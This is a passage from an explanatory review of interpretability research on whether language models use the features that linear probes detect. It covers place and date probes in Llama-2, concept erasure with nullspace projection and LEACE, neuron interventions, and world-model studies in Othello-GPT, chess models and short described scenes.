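Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books, and 17,381 American places, from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He fitted the probe to half the items and tested it on the rest.

For time, the probe best predicted a function that was almost the date itself, so the original choice of target was close to optimal. For space, the best function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. Three spatial functions stood out from the others at every layer. As in the original study, the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

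The functions after the first are hard to interpret because any rotation of them describes the same curve. Modell therefore rotated the first 5 functions of time and the first 32 functions of place so that each was close to zero for most items. The rotated time functions separated the decades 1950s through 2010s from one another, and many of the rotated place functions each corresponded to a single American state.

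A date stored only along a straight line couldn't produce the result for decades. A weighted sum of one coordinate can only rise or only fall as the date increases, so it can't be high for the 1980s and low both before and after. The activations must therefore hold several functions of the date. But the separation is only approximate. The five rotated time functions had R² scores between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test items, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the date itself reached 0.79 on the same model.

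The spatial result has two possible explanations. Llama-2 may store locations on a smooth surface that bends enough for a weighted sum to isolate Ohio, or it may have a separate feature for each state, which the smoothness penalty blurs into a surface. The second explanation would also fit the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured, with states among them.

### Steering release years

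Modell also tested whether the time curve affects what the model writes. He fitted a three-dimensional curve at each layer and chose 1,400 works from the test items, 200 from each decade. For each work, he gave the model a prompt that asked for its release date and recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 as the completion. He then repeated the run with a change at the last token of the title:

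$$x \leftarrow x + 100\,\hat\phi(z),$$

where $z$ was the target year. With 32 layers and 70 target years, this made 2,240 interventions per prompt. He scored each one by the probability that the completed year was within two years of the target.

The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work came out. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20, although a probe can still recover the date there. This is probably because attention has copied the date to later positions by then. Engels and colleagues found that information about the day reaches the end of the prompt at layers 15 to 17 in their models, and that their interventions stopped working at those layers too.

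The model still nearly always completed the prompt with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the added vector didn't simply disrupt its output. But success was partial and depended heavily on the target year. The multiplier of 100 also pushes the activation far beyond the fitted curve, whereas a multiplier of 1 would match the curve's scale. Modell's comparison of steered and unsteered runs shows that the added vectors influence the year, but not that following a curve works better than moving along a single straight direction for dates.

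## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model uses a feature at some layer if changing only that feature there would change the model's output. Modell's experiment with release years changed activations while Llama-2 was running and recorded how its answers changed. Most of the other evidence on places and dates comes from saved activations, which can show that a feature is linearly available but not whether anything later in the network depends on it.

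### Properties that cannot help with the task

The experiment Belinkov describes, in which probes found a property that was useless for the task, comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020). The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, every sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three answers. In a second version every subject was singular, and in a third every object was. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property varied.

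The table gives probe accuracy for one of these networks, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
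| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless barely changed the probe's accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the static GloVe embeddings that the networks started with, since accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the word vectors started out random. Even with random starting vectors, the probe did better than chance.

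The properties meant to be constant still varied somewhat, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically, and their method agreed with existing labels on only 88 to 89% of sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings of a's and b's, and the network had to predict whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they made the network's vectors smaller, the probe's accuracy fell while the network's stayed the same. Training apparently puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information it doesn't need.

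These probes had a hidden layer, so their scores do not strictly measure linear availability. The experiments also show only that the property was useless for the task. A useless letter could still affect a trained network's answers by accident, and finding out whether it does requires changing the activations.

### Projecting out a direction

One such change is to erase the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest method removes the part of the activation $h$ that lies along the probe vector $w$:

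$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Afterwards $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so this probe gives the same reading for all of them. Other probes may still recover the feature. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the representation vectors were (1, 0) for "in Europe" and (1, 1) for "after 1900", and the probe (1, −1) read "in Europe" perfectly. The third column below shows the activations after projecting out (1, −1). The last column shows the result of LEACE, another method described later.

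| Event | Activation | Probe vector projected out | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| In Europe only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| After 1900 only | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) |

After the projection, being in Europe still adds 0.5 to both coordinates. A new linear classifier with a threshold at 0.25 would get three of the four events right.

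Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by training a linear classifier, projecting out its direction, and repeating both steps on what is left until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round would remove the diagonal direction (1, 1). That would erase "in Europe" but also the date, because no dimensions would be left.

### Amnesic probing

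Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from BERT's 768-dimensional final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. In the experiment below, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any erasure because the words were visible in the input.

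| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
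| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A linear probe can read where phrases start and end from BERT's final layer far better than chance, yet erasing this information there slightly improved BERT's predictions. The computation after that layer therefore doesn't seem to depend on it. BERT may still use the information in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

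The result for the 12 parts of speech is good evidence that BERT uses this information, because erasing it did far more damage than random removal. The type of damage also fits the loss of part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" in some sentences.

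The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker. The method removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

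Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results for phrases alone show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), found a way to erase a feature from linear probes in one step. For a single label, their formula can be written as

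$$h' = h - \frac{\beta \cdot (h - \mu)}{\beta \cdot c}\, c,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\beta$ is the probe vector from a least-squares regression, and $c$ lists the covariance of each activation entry with the label. LEACE therefore reads the feature with its probe vector and subtracts it along $c$. If the feature is uncorrelated with all the others, $c$ points along its representation vector. In the example, with the four events equally common, $c$ points along (1, 0). The last column of the events table shows that LEACE makes European and other events identical and leaves the date fully readable.

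Erasure from linear probes works exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activation. If these averages are all equal, the predictor's outputs can differ between classes only in how they spread around a shared average. With a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, that spread never lowers the expected loss, so no linear predictor can beat a constant. Belrose and colleagues also prove that, of all maps of the form $Ph + b$ that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For numerical labels such as latitude, the guarantee covers only squared error, and it means that the best linear probe has an R² of 0.

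*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* repeated the amnesic probing of BERT with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions at each layer, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still didn't completely erase part-of-speech information. Nullspace projection harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE harmed them most at layer 11 and had only mild effects before layer 8. Because nullspace projection removed so many dimensions, the damage at layer 6 can't be attributed specifically to the loss of part-of-speech information.

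Because LEACE makes small edits, it can also be applied at every layer of a model. The researchers did this to erase part-of-speech information, then measured how badly each model predicted text, in bits per byte.

| Model | No change | Random directions removed | LEACE | An older one-step method | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
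| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a model that ignores context and uses only each token's frequency. That model gets no grammatical information from context either, so at least some of Pythia's loss must come from later layers receiving activations unlike any in training. The random control is also lenient, because a few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little of the activations' variance.

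### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE guarantees that linear probes can't recover the erased feature, but a single neuron still might. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank the members of two groups after LEACE, which makes the groups' averages equal but not necessarily their distributions.

Suppose that after erasure some weighted sum $r$ is always 0 for events outside Europe. For European events it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, so both groups average 0. If the groups are equally large, a threshold at −0.5 still classifies five out of six events correctly. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(-r)$ would output 1 for two-thirds of European events and 0 for every other event, so it could still use the feature.

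Several neurons together can recover even more. For the product $x_1 x_2$, both classes have an average activation of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. One layer with two neurons would then make the product linearly available. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering a feature without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

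Something like this recovery happened in BERT when Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech at one of the first seven layers. Probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual, because those layers had rebuilt most of that information from what was left. So a model may still be using a feature even if erasing it at an early layer doesn't change the output.

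### Neurons for place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark looked in Llama-2's weights for signs that the model uses what the probe reads. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights have a high cosine similarity with the probe vector, meaning the two point in nearly the same direction. A neuron with similar input weights computes nearly the same weighted sum as the probe, and one with similar output weights adds to the residual stream along the probe's direction.

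Gurnee and Tegmark looked for the neurons whose weights were most similar to their trained probes. When they used those weights as probes, the readings followed the true places and dates for all types of entity in the data. They call these neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses the features, since no one trained the neurons on coordinates. The neurons are good evidence that parts of the network read or write something closely related to place and date. But Gurnee and Tegmark picked them for their similarity from several hundred thousand in the smallest model alone, and a neuron's input weights don't show what effect its output has.

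They therefore also intervened on one neuron in Llama-2-7B, number 3610 in layer 19, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompts named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at every token, trying a series of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a famous song, film and book). For comparison, they did the same with the first nine neurons in the layer.

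The experiment shows that the neuron can influence a date in the output. Three prompts can't show how reliably it does so, and nine neurons are a small comparison group. If one neuron in twenty could shift the decade, a random sample of nine would still include none of them 63% of the time.

In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. For two neurons linked to place and two linked to time, they list the ten contexts in which the model's loss rose most.

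| Neuron (layer.number) | Largest rise in loss | What the ten contexts have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 20.7573 (place) | 2.11 | Seven break off just before a climate code, and the others concern temperatures or seasons |
| 20.7423 (place) | 1.97 | Five continue with "Europe", two with "Western" or "Southern" |
| 18.9387 (time) | 2.25 | Mostly titles of songs and albums from the early 1990s |
| 19.3610 (time) | 1.08 | Seven break off at or inside a title, and two in the middle of a year |

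With the usual natural logarithms, a rise of 2.1 means that the correct token became about eight times less likely. The first two lists are consistent with the neurons carrying geographical information, though the first could equally come from a neuron for tropical climates. The last list fits less well, because the neuron that shifted decades in the first experiment mattered most for titles. Perhaps a date helps narrow down the title, or the neuron responds to pop culture more generally.

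For any neuron, even one unrelated to geography, we could list the ten contexts where ablating it raises the loss most. Without the average rise in loss, or such lists for other neurons, we can't tell how much the model depends on these four neurons.

### Moving a city

*More than Correlation* used probes to move cities around inside GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The method changes the activation for a city's name in small steps that reduce the probe's error for a chosen location. For a linear probe that predicts one coordinate with an error of $e = w \cdot h + b - y$, the squared error has the gradient $2ew$, so each step is

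$$h \leftarrow h - 2e\,w.$$

The edit therefore moves the activation along the probe vector.

In the first test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. Editing an earlier layer to move cities closer to their true locations made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and adding random noise had no effect. Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not enough to change the predicted country. The edit therefore reaches the last layer in a form that a classifier can use. But the researchers trained that classifier, so the test doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses the location for its own predictions.

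The second test used GPT-Neo's own output. The prompt gave a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of", and the researchers edited the activation at the city's last token in layer 12. Eighty steps towards the true location raised the share of correct answers by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550 prompts. When the edits instead went 80 steps away from it, the share fell by 0.496, to almost zero. The researchers take this as evidence that the model uses the location information the probe reads. They suggest that the model was already about as good at the task as it could be, so more accurate coordinates could barely improve its answers.

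The large drop may have a simpler cause. If the probe is linear with squared error, each step towards the target multiplies the error by $1 - 2\|w\|^2$, and each step away multiplies it by $1 + 2\|w\|^2$. If these factors were 0.95 and 1.05, 80 steps would shrink an error of 10 degrees to 0.2 degrees in one direction and increase it to about 500 degrees in the other, far outside the range of real coordinates. An edit that large could ruin the model's answer even if the model never used the coordinate. The small improvement is harder to explain this way, but it is so small that it provides little evidence of how much GPT-Neo relies on coordinates.

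### Changing a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, kept their edits within the normal range. They asked Llama-2-13B for facts such as a person's birth year or a town's population, and fitted a regression from its activations to its answers, right or wrong, for 1,000 well-known entities per property. They used partial least squares, which predicts from a few directions, chosen because the activations vary strongly along them and together with the answers. Seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91.

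They then pushed the activations for 100 new entities along one direction at a time. They varied the size of the push in 80 steps over the range seen in the training data, and applied it to five neighbouring layers so that later layers couldn't easily undo it. Without a push, the model correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Along one direction, its answers ran from 1880 at one end to 2012 at the other, mostly in order. Its answers were less orderly along the direction most strongly associated with them, where a moderate push backwards gave 1619 and a stronger one gave 1815.

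A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well an intervention worked. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43, yet one of the easiest to change. Longitude was easier to predict, with an R² of at least 0.79, but harder to change.

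The answers also didn't change in proportion to the push. For the German town of Zittau, the first step upwards changed the model's answer for the population from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps raised it to 7.5 billion, the population of the Earth.

Heinzerling and Inui checked for side effects by pushing along the directions for one property and asking about another. Some side effects are reasonable, such as a later birth year leading to a later year of death, where the correlation was 0.68. The average over all other properties was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. In Llama-2-7B the two averages were even closer, at 0.53 for other properties and 0.65 for the intended ones. They suggest that different properties share a general direction from small to large numbers, particularly in the smaller model. If so, much of what looks like a change of birth year could be a push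 towards larger numbers of any kind.

They don't show whether a model would use an edited position to answer a question such as who was born earlier, Einstein or Popper. This test would resemble the one Ernest Davis proposed for misplaced cities. A changed answer would be stronger evidence than a changed year, because the answer is a name, and a general push towards larger numbers wouldn't favour either name.

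### How an intervention can mislead

A successful intervention shows that the edit affects the output, but the edit may have changed more than the intended feature. In the two-dimensional example, adding the probe vector for "in Europe" also lowers the date reading. This would change the output of a later neuron that reads only the date, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses "in Europe".

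Adding the representation vector instead would avoid this, but researchers have to estimate that vector from data, and features that occur together are hard to separate. Correlated features are also a problem for erasure. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, then after a perfect linear erasure of one, no linear probe can predict the other with an R² above $1 - \rho^2$. For example, if latitude and average temperature had a correlation of −0.8, erasing latitude would leave at most 36% of the variance in temperature linearly available. A model that uses only temperature would then do worse, which would make it look as though the model had been using latitude.

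A large edit can also create an effect that the model never produces by itself. Let $r$ be a reading that lies between 0 and 1 on all ordinary inputs, and suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(r - 3)$. On ordinary inputs the neuron always outputs 0, so the feature has no effect through it. If a researcher adds 5 to the reading, the neuron outputs between 2 and 3 and may change the model's answer. Modell's edits to release years, which used a multiplier of 100, may have this problem. It is less likely in Heinzerling and Inui's experiments, which used a range of edit sizes.

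A failed intervention can also mislead, because the model may still use the feature. Attention may already have copied it to other positions by the edited layer, as probably happened in Modell's experiment after layer 15, or later layers may rebuild it, as BERT's did with parts of speech.

Interventions are most convincing when they have a specific effect that the researcher could predict. For instance, removing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku substantially increased its errors only where a line break came next. No experiment described here comes as close to isolating the features for places and dates. Effects are easier to predict in board games, because the rules determine which moves should become legal when a piece changes.

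## What have probes found in board games and described scenes?

The rules of a board game determine the exact state of the board after any sequence of moves, so researchers can label every position without error. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a test for language models partly for this reason. Place names are harder to test with because Llama-2 may never have learned where some of the places are, and no rule specifies how a text should continue if a city's location were changed.

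Games also remove the problem of word associations. A token for a move is the same whatever the board looks like, so static embeddings can't encode the state of the board, and the network has to compute it from the whole sequence of moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, describes such domains as the source of the clearest evidence for world models in language models.

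### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

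Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, because the four central squares are full from the start. The model started with random weights and learned only from sequences of moves, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between human players.

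In games it had never seen, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

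| Probe | Random weights | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, but the probe with a hidden layer recovered almost the whole board from the trained networks. That probe did badly on the random network, so it couldn't have computed the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

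### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the version trained on random games again, this time labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white as labels, the best scores were 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a probe with a hidden layer.

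The difference follows from how the two kinds of label are related. For a given disc, let $m$ be +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m\,t.$$

This is the product label from the first section, which no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can predict. If a share $p$ of the positions are black's turns, and "mine" and "yours" are equally common on both players' turns, the best weight for predicting $c$ from $m$ is the average of $c\,m = m^2 t = t$, which is $2p - 1$.

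| Positions used to fit and test the probe | Best weight on $m$ | R² for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black's turns only | +1 | 1 |
| White's turns only | −1 | 1 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe for colour would therefore work if it were trained on only one player's turns, but the two players' turns would require opposite weights. These weights cancel when the training data include both players' turns.

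The black-and-white probe still got 75% of squares right because it could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. With 53% of squares empty, a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of every disc would score $53 + 47/2$, or about 76.5%. Garg repeated the comparison on the same model in 2026, got 74.5% for the black-and-white probe, and concluded that distinguishing occupied squares from empty ones is enough to explain that score. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%.

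A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ by $t$ itself, which explains why it succeeded with black and white. The random-weight control couldn't reveal that the probe was doing this part of the computation, because a random network doesn't provide $m$. In Garg's test, the probe with a hidden layer scored 89.2% for black and white but 98.5% for "mine" and "yours", presumably because learning the multiplication is harder than reading the answer directly.

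Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the model's task. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between two of the current player's, whichever colour is playing. Neurons that use "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply one rule on every turn, instead of needing separate rules for black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, so each head collects either the current player's moves or the opponent's.

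One of their baselines looks wrong. They report that a linear probe trained on a network with random weights got only 34 to 37% of squares right, which is much worse than always guessing "empty". In the earlier study, linear probes on random networks reached 71 to 73%, which is more plausible and still far below 99.6%.

### Changing a disc inside the model

Both teams tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes read. They gave it the opening moves of a game, edited its activations to change one disc on the board they represent, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. If that board had seven legal moves, for example, they took the model's top seven predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong prediction counted as two errors.

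Li and colleagues used gradient descent to edit the activations so that their non-linear probe's output moved closer to the changed board. They did this at the last move's position, from a middle layer through the final one. In 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 positions that can't arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model wasn't just recalling familiar positions.

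The edits could work even though the underlying representation was linear, so their success was weaker evidence for a non-linear representation than it seemed. The gradient of a non-linear probe depends on the activation, so to make a disc black, it can point towards "mine" on black's turns and towards "yours" on white's turns.

Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, which gave an average of 0.10 errors. When they removed a disc by adding the vector for "empty", the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02. These tests are much more specific than the ones on cities and birth years, because the correct answer is a set of squares that depends on the changed disc and the discs around it. An edit that only disrupted the model, or pushed it towards one token, would fail.

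### What else Othello-GPT computes

A square becomes occupied when a player moves there and then stays occupied, so attention heads can track occupied squares just by copying earlier moves to the current position. A linear probe applied after the first attention layer, before any MLP layer, distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found in the model's weights that the vector the heads copy for a move points nearly opposite to the probe vector for "empty" on that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.

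Linear probes could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" vector for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had kept its colour. This surprised the researchers because, although a program could track the board by applying each move's flips to the previous board, an eight-layer transformer can't do 60 such updates in sequence.

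The board doesn't explain all of the model's predictions, however. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. This still happened when Nanda and colleagues counted only the squares needed to make each move legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing a disc late in the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside other methods.

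### When a linear probe fails because of its label

The linear probe for colour failed for the same reason as the probe for an angle on a circle. The layer represented closely related properties linearly, but the label was a non-linear function of them. The model didn't use black and white, the obvious labels to someone looking at the board.

Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. Suppose a model calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. This could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A linear probe would give different scores for the two labels, even though the network is the same.

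The best label may also describe a group of squares rather than a single square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies models trained on step-by-step solutions to problems whose constraints apply to groups of cells. It describes a linear representation organised by these groups, whereas work on Othello found one feature per cell. The representation forms by the middle layers and keeps the same geometry throughout a solution.

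When a linear probe fails, researchers should try other labels, especially ones that would make the network's task simpler, before concluding that the property is missing or encoded non-linearly. But trying many labels makes a lucky success more likely, so they should test the chosen label on fresh data and, if possible, by intervention.

### Chess and the strength of the players

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the training set was too small, and trained two models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games. The models read the games in standard notation, one character at a time. "Nf3", for example, means that a knight moves to f3, but the reader has to work out which square it leaves. More than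 99.5% of the models' moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of their games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions at white's moves and another on positions at black's, which avoids the problem with colour in Othello. On 10,000 unseen games, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75%, largely by recognising empty squares.

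Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model. The larger model took twice as many layers to compute the board and represented it slightly more accurately, although it could have finished by layer 6 and used the remaining layers to select a move.

To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe vector from the residual stream. Without the edit, the larger model usually still tried to move the piece, so only 40.5% of its moves were legal on a board without it. The edit raised this to 92.0%.

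The edited model treated the removed piece's square as empty in at least some cases. If the edit had only made the model less likely to move that piece, nearly all of its moves would also have been legal on the original board, but only 85.4% were. The difference between this figure and the result above means that at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only on the board without the piece, for example because another piece moved onto the empty square. After the edit, the probes also read the positions of other pawns less clearly.

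Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, as measured by Elo ratings that came with the training games but were never shown to the models. A linear probe on the larger model could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. Estimating skill helps to predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones.

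Adding a "skill vector" to the larger model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting one lowered it to 11.9%. Adding the vector had a much bigger effect when games began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which supports Karvonen's explanation that the model was imitating the weak players who would produce such positions.

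Karvonen got the best skill vectors by subtracting the average activation in low-skill games from the average in high-skill games. For a yes-or-no feature, this difference points along the vector $c$ that LEACE uses, so it estimates the representation vector. In the smaller model, on games with random openings, the difference vector raised the win rate to 31.3%, while the best probe vector raised it to 24.7%. For the larger model, the two win rates were close, at 43.2% and 42.2%.

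### Beakers and locked doors in short texts

These models were trained only on games, and the state of the board is central to their task. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already looked for similar information about state in BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned both models on two kinds of short text. One kind lists the contents of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from TextWorld, which generates text adventures where a player picks up keys and opens chests.

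The probe predicted which statements were true at the end, such as that a beaker contained one unit of red. For the beakers, its only input was the activations at the words that gave a beaker's original contents. Because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, these activations can include information from later instructions. The scores below count a beaker or object as correct only if every prediction about it was right, and a scene only if everything in it was correct.

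| Method | Beakers | All beakers in a scene | Objects in TextWorld | Whole TextWorld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Linear probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Linear probe on random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

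T5 had to compute some of this information from context. The contents of 37.3% of the beakers had changed, and T5's probe must have been right about at least a third of these, even if it was right about every unchanged beaker. But it was only modestly more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed. In TextWorld, guessing each object's most frequent state gives 81.8%, so the scores for whole scenes are better evidence. The probe's accuracy came mainly from pretraining. T5 without fine-tuning reached 74.1% for beakers, whereas the best model with fine-tuning but no pretraining reached 62.8%.

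The researchers intervened using two texts with the same initial beakers, one that ended by emptying the first beaker and one that ended by emptying the second. They copied the activations at the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, so that the combined activations should represent two empty beakers, a situation that neither text described. In 75.4% of cases, T5's next instruction was possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

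The model therefore uses something stored at those words to keep track of the beaker. But copying whole activations replaces everything at those positions, so it doesn't test the particular directions the probe found. The researchers also don't establish whether the models' mistakes in writing the next instruction come from mistakes in representing the scene.

### Above, below, left and right

Four years later, in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of three-dimensional space in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They used template sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from about 60 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. A tenth of the objects appeared only in the test set. Linear probes identified the relation with 1.00 accuracy at all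 three layers in the main analysis, and probes with a hidden layer did no better.

These scores are weak evidence of a spatial model, because every sentence states the relation and the probe only has to distinguish six phrases. Averaged static word vectors would probably be enough, since "above" and "below" have different vectors. Testing on new objects doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the phrases stay the same. In the beaker texts, by contrast, the answer often differed from the only explicit description of the beaker. A comparable spatial test might use a text which says that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, and probe for the relation between the lamp and the table.

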